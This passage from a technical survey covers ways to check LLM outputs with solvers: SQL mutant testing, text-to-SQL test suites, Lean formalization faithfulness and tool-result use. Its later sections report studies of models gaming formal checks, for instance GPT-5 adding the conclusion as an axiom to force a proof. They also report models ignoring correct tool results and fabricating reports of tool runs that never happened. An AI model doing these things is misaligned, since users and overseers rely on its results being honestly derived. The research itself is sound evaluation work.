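Random values work well for polynomials, which are formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, so x + y has degree 1 and x × y has degree 2.

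A standard result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often two different polynomials can agree. Suppose neither has a degree above *d*, and the tester picks a value for each variable independently from a set *S*, with every value equally likely. Then:

probability that the two results are equal ≤ *d* / |*S*|

Here |*S*| is the number of values in the set. With one variable, the bound holds because subtracting one polynomial from the other leaves a polynomial of degree *d* or less, which can equal zero at no more than *d* values. The lemma gives the same bound for any number of variables.

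For *d* = 2 and 100 possible values, the probability is at most 2%. For three independent sets of values it is at most 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The true probability is often much lower. Among whole numbers from 1 to 100, x + y and x × y agree only at (2, 2), which is 1 of 10,000 pairs.

The bound describes how likely a particular wrong formula is to pass. The chance that a passing formula is wrong also depends on how often the language component writes wrong formulas.

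The bound is also weaker when there are few values to choose from, rising to 40% with only five. The lemma does not apply as stated when a word problem's conditions prevent the tester from choosing its numbers independently, such as when the number of sweets must be divisible by the number of children.

Formulas with division need to be cross-multiplied before the lemma applies. If b and d are not zero, the fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when a × d = c × b, so the lemma can be applied to these two products. The lemma doesn't cover rounding or integer division.

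### Branches and thresholds

SyReLM's bus program, described earlier, checks whether `x1 + x2 > 36`. Suppose a user asks whether a bus is over its limit of 36 people, and the language component writes `>=` instead of `>`. The right and wrong programs give different answers only when `x1 + x2` is exactly 36. If a tester picks both numbers at random from 1 to 100, only 35 of the 10,000 pairs add up to 36. Three random tests would miss the mistake about 99% of the time, while one test with 20 and 16 would find it.

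The lemma does not help with a program that has a branch, because such a program is not a single polynomial. It can use different formulas on either side of a threshold, and a wrong program can match the right one everywhere except at the threshold. The tester therefore has to look at the expression to choose values. For whole numbers, a good rule is to test each threshold and the numbers just below and above it.

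### Building rows that expose wrong queries

SQL queries contain many such conditions, and database researchers have developed systematic ways to choose rows that test them. *Data Generation for Testing and Grading SQL Queries* (Chandra, Chawda et al., 2014) builds on the observation that wrong queries often differ from the correct one by a small change, and calls a query with such a change a *mutant*. A dataset *kills* a mutant if the mutant and the original query return different results on it, which makes the dataset a distinguishing instance for the two.

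For a query that lists courses with more than 6 credits, the table shows which of three courses each version of the condition includes.

| Condition | 5 credits | 6 credits | 7 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `credits > 6` (correct) | no | no | yes |
| `credits >= 6` | no | yes | yes |
| `credits = 6` | no | yes | no |
| `credits <> 6` (not equal) | yes | no | yes |
| `credits < 6` | yes | no | no |
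| `credits <= 6` | yes | yes | no |
| No condition | yes | yes | yes |

Every row of the table is different, so three courses are enough to distinguish the correct condition from all six mutants. Only the course with exactly 6 credits distinguishes `>` from `>=`. Because a few well-chosen test rows kill a whole class of mutants, Chandra and colleagues' XData system never has to write the mutants out.

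Exposing mistakes in combining tables requires a different kind of row. An inner join of departments and courses lists only the departments that have a course. A left outer join also lists departments without one and leaves their course columns empty. If every department in the test database has a course, the two queries return the same rows, but adding one department without courses makes their results differ.

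For functions that summarize a column, such as `MAX`, `SUM` and `COUNT`, XData uses three rows, two with the same value and one with a different value. The repeated value distinguishes `COUNT`, which gives 3, from `COUNT(DISTINCT)`, which ignores duplicates and gives 2. Two functions can still give the same result by coincidence, as `MAX` and `COUNT(DISTINCT)` do when the values are 1, 1 and 2. With 5, 5 and 8, `MAX` gives 8 and `COUNT(DISTINCT)` still gives 2.

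To build a dataset, XData treats each cell of the new tables as an unknown. It turns the database's rules and the query's conditions into constraints, adds a constraint for the kind of mutant the dataset should kill, and uses an SMT solver to find values. The difference the mutant causes must also reach the final result. For example, if the query joins courses with enrolments and then keeps only courses with at least 6 credits, a row that tests the join must describe a course with at least 6 credits. Otherwise, both the query and the mutant will discard it.

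Chandra and colleagues tested the method on students' answers to 14 questions from a database course at IIT Bombay. XData produced between 2 and 25 datasets per correct query, typically with fewer than five rows per table. Overall, these datasets exposed more wrong answers than two sample databases from a textbook, and on many questions they exposed more than the teaching assistants had. For one question, the textbook data had no course with two instructors in the relevant term, so it could not reveal that a student had forgotten to remove duplicates.

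XData builds its rows from the correct query, so it can miss errors that involve values found only in the student's query. If the correct condition is `x > 3` and a student writes `x > 3 AND x <> 2674`, its datasets are unlikely to include 2674. Chandra and colleagues suggest also building datasets from the student's query but did not do so because of the extra computation. They found no such mistake among their students' answers. A language component may make different mistakes from students, so an engineer testing one has good reason to choose test values using the numbers in both the correct query and the component's query.

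### Test suites for text-to-SQL systems

Researchers usually score a text-to-SQL system, which translates questions into SQL, by running its query and a human-written reference query on one database. If the results match, the generated query counts as correct. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) replaced the single database with a small set of databases chosen to make different queries return different results.

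"Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites" starts with the reference queries for 1,034 questions in the Spider benchmark and generates an average of 94 slightly altered versions, or mutants, of each, for example by changing `age >= 34` to `age > 34` or dropping a condition. It then creates 1,000 random databases for each set of table definitions, mixing in constants from the reference query and values close to them. It keeps a database only if the reference query returns a different result from a mutant that matched it on every database already kept. This leaves an average of 42 databases per question.

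On Spider's original databases, 5% of the mutated queries returned the same results as their reference queries. With the random databases, the share fell below 1%, and most of the remaining mutants were equivalent to the reference. When Zhong and colleagues rescored 21 text-to-SQL systems, accuracy averaged 6.5 points lower than with the original database alone, and 11.0 points lower on the hardest questions.

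Random rows can fail to expose a wrong query, as one of the surviving mutants shows. The reference query counts dogs younger than the average age, and the mutant also counts dogs of exactly average age. The two queries return different counts only when the table contains such a dog, and a random table rarely does. A table with a single dog would expose the mutant, because that dog's age is the average. This is one reason to include very small databases in a test.

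Developers can also use mutants to measure their own tests. *DatalogBench* (2026) checks programs in the logic language Datalog by running them on test data. It reports that one dataset per problem killed 81.9% of 1,521 mutants and all the datasets together killed 94.7%. Some of the survivors may be equivalent to the correct program, so 100% may not be achievable.

### Searching for a separating database

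Newer tools search for a database on which a given pair of queries returns different results, instead of preparing a test suite in advance. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) writes both queries as constraints, adds the requirement that their results differ, and passes everything to an SMT solver. For the conditions `id > 1` and `id > 2`, the solver finds a table with one row, where `id` is 2. If the solver finds a database, the tool runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

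They applied this to ten text-to-SQL systems on the 1,533 development questions of the BIRD benchmark, checking only the queries that had passed BIRD's own single-database test. Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 points. The top-ranked system fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which put it in fourth place. The solver found its separating databases in under four seconds on average.

SpotIt considers only databases with at most five rows per table, so even if it finds no difference, the queries might still differ on a larger database. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) criticizes treating such a result as proof of equivalence. An earlier tool, VeriEQL, had reported one set of query pairs as checked, but a fifth of them were not equivalent. Two of those pairs differed only on databases with more than a thousand rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues found few additional differences when they raised the limit from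 three rows to seven, but that doesn't rule out differences that appear only with many more rows.

A solver also depends on someone having described SQL's behaviour correctly, and database engines differ. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, give two ways of averaging the ages 20 and 21:

| Database engine | `AVG(age)` | `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` |
|---|---|---|
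| SQLite | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

VeriEQL classifies the two queries as equivalent, which is wrong for SQLite. An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, avoids the problem by running both queries on the developer's database engine. It fills small tables from a short list of values. For whole numbers, the list starts with 0, 1 and NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. If a query contains `age >= 20`, the tool adds 19, 20 and 21. Because it takes numbers from both queries, it would also try 2674, which appears in the student's query above.

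Across 26,665 pairs of queries, SQLWitness took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair and found differences in 5% to 88% more pairs than earlier tools. Every difference it reports is real on that engine, but it can miss some. An and Rigger therefore suggest running it first, then using a slower solver on the remaining pairs.

### Searching for hard versions of a problem

The methods so far test an expression that the language component has already written. They can't show whether the component would write a wrong one for another version of the same question. The previous section used random versions to test this, but a symbolic template can have far more versions than anyone can run, and a random sample may miss the few that cause failures.

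Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for those versions directly. The name stands for logic-preserving difficulty scaling: the search changes names, numbers and other details but leaves the solution method alone. It scores each version by how much the model's response differs from the responses it gives when it is right:

1. Collect up to 200 correct responses to other versions of the same template.
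2. For each response, average the model's internal activity over the whole text, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. This gives a list of numbers, *h*.
3. Calculate the mean of these lists, *μ*, and their covariance, *Σ*, which records how much the correct responses vary and in which directions.
4. Score a new response as (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

This score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, is high when a response differs from the correct responses in ways that correct responses rarely differ from each other. Mondorf and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with templates from GSM-Symbolic. When they compared a wrongly answered version of a template with a correctly answered version of the same template, the wrong one had the higher score 80% of the time. A simpler score, which counts the edits needed to turn a response into the most similar correct one, reached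 78%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to the model's predictions, reached 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

The search is a *beam search*, which keeps a small group of promising versions of a problem and tries to improve them in rounds. In each round, it changes one name or number at a time in each version it has kept and adds some random versions. It then narrows these to 16 for each kept version, choosing some by a quick score that uses only the problem text and some at random in case that score is misleading. The model answers the chosen versions, and the search keeps the 16 with the highest full scores. Over 15 rounds, it examines up to 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 versions of one template.

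Mondorf and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They measured how much accuracy dropped from the original GSM8K questions to the versions examined in the search. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy dropped by 17.6%, compared with 9.7% for the same number of random versions. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Across the models, the search produced drops up to five times as large as random sampling did.

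Each of the seven models handled both the language understanding and the computation. Responses with medium scores typically contained small arithmetic errors, which a solver would prevent, while those with high scores often contained severe failures. The drops could therefore be smaller in a split system, but the experiment does not show by how much.

The search could work on a split system with some changes. The language component would write an expression for each version, and software would evaluate it on several sets of values and compare the results with the template's solution. This would catch a wrong formula even if it happened to give the right answer on the version's own numbers.

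Scoring would be harder to adapt. With the numbers masked, correct expressions for one template look almost identical. Many versions would therefore have an edit distance of zero, leaving little to guide the search. The model's internal activity might provide a more useful signal, but developers who use a closed model through an outside service can't normally see it.

### Why a worst case is not a failure rate

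After six rounds of the search, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the 16 kept versions was 0% for the median template. The search had found versions the model could not solve, but across all the versions examined, the model's error rate was about 28%. Even that rate is higher than it would be on ordinary questions, because the search favours difficult ones.

Suppose a template has 10,000 versions and the language component writes a wrong formula for 20 of them, a failure rate of 0.2%. A random sample of 100 versions has about an 82% chance of including none of the 20. If a search kept 16 of the 20, accuracy measured on those 16 would be 0%. The search is better for discovering the fault, but a random sample gives a better estimate of how often it occurs. That sample should also reflect the values users enter, which may be quite different from an even spread over the template.

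A test can also reject a good database query because of data that may never occur in use. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball results with a column for whether team A won and columns for both scores. Checking whether A won should always give the same result as checking whether A scored more points. But a random database can contain a game that A won with fewer points, so the test would reject a query that used one check when the reference used the other. Developers can prevent this by stating rules such as "the winning team has the higher score" and allowing only test data that obeys them.

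### Why tests still need a reference

A distinguishing instance shows that two expressions differ but not which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the differences they found for the top-ranked system. The human-written reference was wrong in most cases, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. The drop from 71.3% to 57.8% therefore does not measure how many extra translation errors the system made.

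In one example, the question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query contains this condition:

```
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The reference query was meant to exclude both `-` and `+-`. But SQL evaluates the two sides of `OR` separately and treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. The generated query correctly excluded both. On BIRD's database, the two queries returned the same date of birth, which hid the mistake in the reference.

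Comparing several systems can help find faulty references. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed BIRD's test but differed from the reference on another database. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a problem with the reference in 31 of these cases, an ambiguous question in 3, and an error in the generated queries in 2. For ambiguous questions, a tester can supply more than one reference. XData lets instructors do this and choose whether an answer must match one reference or all of them.

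LPDS also needs a reference, because it uses correct responses to calculate its scores. Somwase, Das and Sudarshan (2024) point out in *Data Generation for Testing Complex Queries* that a tool for comparing two queries is no use when nobody has a correct query.

The successor to XData can instead build datasets from the query under test, and a tester then checks each small result against the question. If the query says `credits > 6`, the tester sees that a course with exactly 6 credits is missing from the result and can decide whether the user wanted it. For a tester who doesn't know SQL, this is easier than checking the query, but it still depends on reading the question correctly.

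Businesses that repeatedly ask about the same quantities can avoid writing a reference query for every question. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) describes a procedure that instead checks queries against approved, executable definitions of each business metric.

Without a reference, an engineer could have two different models translate the question, then search for a database on which their queries disagree. A person would have to judge only that one small example. If the search finds no disagreement, both queries may still be wrong in the same way, for example if both models counted the pumpkins.

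## Checking that the translation says what the text says

A solver's answer follows from the formal expression it received, whether or not that expression matches the text. Kim and colleagues call a proof *valid* if Lean's kernel accepts it, and treat the faithfulness of the formalization as a separate question. Lean can accept a proof whose axioms (the starting facts and rules) misrepresent the text, or reject one whose axioms are faithful.

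Users' questions usually arrive without a reference expression, so someone or something has to compare the model's expression with the text itself.

### Kinds of translation error

One worked example in Kim and colleagues' prompts has two premises: the cat is blue, and anyone blue is nice. The question is whether the cat is nice. This table applies their four classes of error to the example (`∀ x` means "for every x", and `¬` means "not").

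| Class | Faulty translation | Can Lean prove that the cat is nice? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The rule runs backwards: `Nice x → Blue x` | No |
| Fabrication | An extra axiom: `Nice Cat` | Yes |
| Omission | The rule lacks its condition: `∀ x, Nice x` | Yes |
| Contradiction | Two axioms: `Blue Cat` and `¬Blue Cat` | Yes, and also that it is not nice |

The last row follows because a contradiction implies every statement in standard logic. The right answer is yes, which three of the four faulty translations can still produce. An engineer who investigated only wrong answers would therefore find just the backwards rule.

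These classes describe the faulty expression. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, look instead at what the model lacked, which could be an understanding of the text or knowledge of the formal language. In their example, Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, which come in dozens at $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to prove that she must pay at least $344.54. Claude 4 understood the problem but used a function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that doesn't exist in Lean. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a small model trained to write Lean, wrote this condition for the payment *x*:

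```
x = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 ∣ n ∧ n ≥ 550
```

Here *n* has to be the number of donuts, since it must be at least 550 and a multiple of 12. But in the first part, each donut costs $7.49, so the minimum would be 552 × 7.49 = $4,134.48.

Lean rejected both translations, the second because of an unrelated error in the type of *x*. If someone fixed only the type, Lean would accept the statement even though it still misread the problem. The misreading would then be noticed when nobody could prove that the minimum was $344.54. This check works only because the problem includes the right answer. If the model had to supply the answer itself, Lean could accept a proof that Victoria owes $4,134.48.

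Wu and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of examples, one for knowledge of Lean and one for reasoning about the text and how to express it. The model produced at least one correct translation in 16 attempts for 37.9% of the ProverBench problems. That share fell to 25.3% without the reasoning examples, but only to 37.4% without the knowledge examples.

### One pass against two stages

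Kim and colleagues asked whether models exploit the gap between validity and faithfulness. They define *formalization gaming* as translation errors that make a proof possible when a faithful translation would not. An error can meet this definition whether or not the model intended it.

They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, running each set-up three times. The model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises. In the one-pass design, it wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In some runs they left the answer open. In others they told the model to prove a particular answer or report failure, and in a third group they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The two-stage design used the locked translation described earlier.

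Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In one pass, 87% to 99% of the models' outputs compiled. When the models were free to answer true or false, 94% to 98% of their answers were right. When the instructions demanded a proof of the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure.

The evidence leaves some room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and classified 95 as faithful. But a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so something must be wrong in those 95 cases. The benchmark's answer could be wrong, the text could be ambiguous or contradictory, or the judge could have missed an error. The hint also had some effect, as the judge found unfaithful translations behind 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it.

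Separating the stages lowered accuracy for both models on both collections. The table gives the percentage of right answers among the outputs that compiled, with the answer left open.

| Model | FOLIO, one pass | FOLIO, two stages | Multi-LogiEval, one pass | Multi-LogiEval, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 65.7 |

Part of the drop came from unstable translations. The first stage translated a premise beginning with "Someone" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 93.6% of FOLIO problems when it solved them in one pass, but for only 71.9% when it solved them in two stages. The two-stage design also didn't let the model go back and fix a bad translation.

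GPT-5 added axioms despite the lock in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge that the premises left out, 13 added invented facts, and 12 introduced contradictions. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 proved a definite answer 90 times when it worked in two stages and 13 times when it worked in one pass.

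DeepSeek-R1 altered its axioms in only two runs. It made its errors in the first stage, so the locked translation already contained them and comparing the stages did not reveal them.

### Case 177

One FOLIO problem shows both kinds of failure. A premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. The premise concerns a place and the conclusion concerns an event, so a proof needs a rule that connects them, and the problem doesn't include one.

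| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise in Lean | Most medals in a place, Tokyo | Most medals at an event, the last Olympics |
| Conclusion in Lean | Most medals at an event, the last Olympics | Identical to the premise |
| Change in the second stage | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | None |
| Reported answer | Uncertain | True |

The benchmark's answer is "true", so DeepSeek-R1 scored a point and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 had translated the premise faithfully. Its proof compiled, but it reported "uncertain" because it had identified the added axiom as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event would make the theorem trivial, and then used that reading.

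A reader could defend the choice, since most people would take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo games". But the Lean code doesn't show that the model made an assumption. An automatic comparison of the two files reveals GPT-5's extra axiom, but someone has to read the premise beside the code to find DeepSeek-R1's assumption, which the AI judge missed.

The experiment therefore provides evidence both for and against separation. Comparing the stages exposed GPT-5's added axioms, but separating them reduced accuracy and left first-stage errors, such as DeepSeek-R1's, as hard to find as before.

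### Trying to prove the opposite, or False

One check that needs only a theorem prover is to ask for a proof of the claim and, separately, of its negation. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of these proofs can succeed. Kim and colleagues ran this test whenever they told the models which answer to prove. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems in each set-up.

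Most of these were faults in the benchmark. In one story, a premise states that James works in the lab and the next implies that he does not. After the researchers removed eight faulty problems, between 0 and 4 cases remained in each set-up. The test can therefore find contradictory source texts as well as bad translations, but it cannot detect an unfaithful translation that supports only one answer. DeepSeek-R1's version of Case 177 would pass, because its axioms give no way to prove that the United States did not win the most medals.

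A second check is to look for contradictions directly. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) translated everyday and scientific explanations for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They replaced each theorem's conclusion with "False" and ran automatic provers on the modified theorem. If a prover succeeds, the axioms and assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, there may still be a contradiction that it could not find within its time limit.

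Even a complete search would find only one of the four classes of error. Suppose a translation contains the axiom that all animals are mammals. Nothing contradicts it, and from it a prover can correctly conclude that dogs are mammals. Quan and colleagues had a language model check such "all" and "some" claims against knowledge of the world. When they removed this step, the prover accepted slightly more of DeepSeek-V3's explanations on two of three datasets, rising from 95 to 96 and from 90 to 93 out of 100. But people who read samples of the formulas found more errors in "all" and "some", which the prover's success rate did not reveal.

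Comparing a translation with world knowledge can make a faithful translation look wrong when the text is wrong. If the text claims that all animals are mammals, the translation has to preserve that mistake, just as a tutoring system has to preserve a student's error.

### Translating back into English

People who cannot read the formal language can compare the original text with an English version of the expression, and software can make the same comparison. Quan and colleagues used fixed rules to turn formulas into sentences, then measured how similar each sentence was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Their system averaged between 0.60 and 0.79 on the three datasets, compared with 0.42 to 0.67 for an earlier system. The low scores helped show that Llama 3.1 70B tended to add predicates that had no basis in the text. A similarity score is probably less sensitive to a change from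 "some" to "all", since only one short word differs.

Language models can judge meaning more flexibly, but their verdicts can be badly wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared an automatic judge with human reviewers on 244 competition problems. The judge translated each Lean statement back into English and checked the result against the original problem. The table shows the share of problems for which the judge and the reviewers each found the translation correct.

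| Translator | Attempts per problem | Automatic judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was too strict with one attempt but far too lenient towards Herald with 128. Repeated attempts probably explain the reversal, because a translator succeeds if the judge wrongly accepts just one of them. If the judge wrongly accepted 3% of bad translations, and these mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of 128 bad attempts about 98% of the time. A developer who uses a judge to choose among many attempts should therefore have people check a sample of its choices.

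Judges also miss changes in single words. In another FOLIO problem, the conclusion mentions a design by Max, and DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores. The judge in the study by Kim and colleagues did not flag the change. When the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms about formulas that were logically equivalent to the right ones.

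### Comparing independent translations

A developer can also have a model translate the same text several times and see which translations agree. Two Lean statements may look different but mean the same thing, so Wu and colleagues try to prove each one from the other.

"2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both provable, so each can be proved with the other as an assumption, even though they mean different things. Wu and colleagues therefore count two statements as equivalent only if the proof of each uses the other. They search for these proofs with a single automatic command, so the check is fast but counts some equivalent statements as different.

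Kimina-Autoformalizer generated 16 translations of each problem. Equivalent translations were grouped, and one was picked from the largest group. The table shows how often the chosen translation matched a reference translation.

| Benchmark | Single translation | Choice from the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| ProverBench | 13.3% | 17.2% |
| CombiBench | 2.6% | 3.0% |

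Voting helped least where the model was weakest. It works only if the right translation is more common than any single wrong one, so it fails when a model misreads a problem the same way every time. Even the best model in the study, the researchers' own, matched the reference on only 40.5% of FormalMATH-Lite problems and 26.7% of ProverBench problems in one attempt. These figures are underestimates because the comparison is strict.

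### What human reading found in a benchmark

Comparing a translation with a reference is reliable only if the reference is correct. The competition problems that Ospanov and colleagues used come from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, each written in both English and Lean. Researchers had used it for years to measure theorem provers. When Ospanov and colleagues compared the two versions, they found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements.

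Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as formalized because of faults such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Others were easier to prove than the English originals because they left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. A prover gets full credit for proving one of these easier versions without solving the competition problem.

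These faults help explain a large gap between published results. The best reported accuracies on miniF2F were about 97% for translating problems and 69% for proving them. If both figures held when the two steps ran in sequence, about 67% of problems would end with a proof of the original question, but Ospanov and colleagues measured about 36%. The 97% came from an automatic judge, and the 69% was measured on statements that were often too easy.

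A stronger prover, Goedel-V2-7B, did better, but on the original benchmark much of its success came from simplified problems. These are its results on the test half of miniF2F, with Kimina-Autoformalizer as the translator:

| | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepted a proof | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| Lean accepted a proof, and the problem was not greatly simplified | 49.2% | 69.7% |

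People who read Lean found what years of automatic scoring had missed, but these were short statements about school and competition mathematics.

### AI-written mathematics with Lean proofs

Research mathematics now faces this problem on a large scale. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among the theorems with formal proofs. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people rushed to check it with con-leche, a proof checker that Breitner had just created and that has its own correctness proof.

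Lean's developers have worked to make proof checking more reliable, after AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a single command now rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

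But all of these kernels check the same statement, so none of them can detect that it is the wrong one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a condition such as (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0, which looks equivalent to *p* + *q* = *n*, also holds whenever *p* + *q* is less than *n*. With a trick of this kind, the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards.

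The proof passed six kernel checks, but evaluating the statement at 20 exposed the mistranslation, because 3 + 3 is not 20. In the terms of the previous section, 20 is a distinguishing instance. Trying small examples takes little effort when a computer can evaluate the statement, but it can't evaluate many statements in advanced mathematics.

A false statement has no proof, as with the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a proof can be evidence that the statement was translated correctly. Xena calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct. This evidence fails if a slip makes the theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example and Case 177, so a surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is a reason to reread the statement.

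Xena counted the OpenAI theorems from October 2026 that came with Lean code and found that for around 38 of the 290, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

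Checking can also require resources that most readers lack. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory compiling it. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When the theorem matches but the argument does not

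Even if the Lean theorem matches the paper's theorem, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the result compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's proof is still wrong.

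A model that revises its code until Lean accepts it can produce a proof that differs from the original argument, because Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle whether the two match, because someone would still have to check the new English version against both the Lean code and the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean code proves a weaker bound, which uses *m* + 5 derivatives, through a different series. A second bound differs in both formula and method.

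They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. They claim more generally that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This would rule out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it does not show how often a translator fails on ordinary ones.

A reader who needs only the main theorem can rely on the Lean proof after checking the statement. But the Lean code proves the lemma only with *m* + 5 derivatives, so a reader who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 has to check the written argument.

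## Checking that the reported answer came from the solver

Even when the translation is faithful and the solver is correct, the language model can report an answer that it worked out itself. Here are three ways this could happen with the watermelon problem:

| What the model does | Program | Solver's output | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer, then writes a program that prints it | `print(48)` | 48 | 48 |
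| Ignores the solver's result | `print(37 + 11)` | 48 | 78 |
| Reports a run that never took place | `print(37 + 11)` | None | "Python returned 48" |

Models that reason before writing code often solve the problem in their reasoning. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examined 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling, logic puzzles and planning. In 77% of the attempts, the model reached a complete answer before it wrote the program. Most of the programs then computed the answer again, which was wasteful but otherwise harmless.

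Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example of a model ignoring a correct tool result. A problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The model's own reasoning gave 18, Python returned the correct 17, and the model answered 18. The paper tested four models on four sets of mathematics problems, and in every combination, ignoring a correct Python result accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers.

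In tests of tool use, models sometimes produce reports of runs that never happened. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) left two of 22 models out of its main ranking because they wrote answers in the style of tool results without properly executed calls.

### Contract clauses with and without the solver

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often a model's verdict differs from the solver's. They used ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause, *P*, with a claim, *H*, and has one of three labels:

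- entailment, if *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true
- contradiction, if *P* and *H* cannot both be true
- neutral, in all other cases

The study compared three arrangements. In the first, the model classified the text directly. In the second, it translated the text into logical formulas and reasoned over them itself, despite being prompted to run the solver to get the verdict. In the third, the SMT solver Z3 checked the formulas. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is calculated from the two before it, counting unusable programs as wrong answers.

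| Model | Model alone | Model over formulas | Z3 | Unusable programs | Z3, usable programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 | 59.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 | 59.0 |

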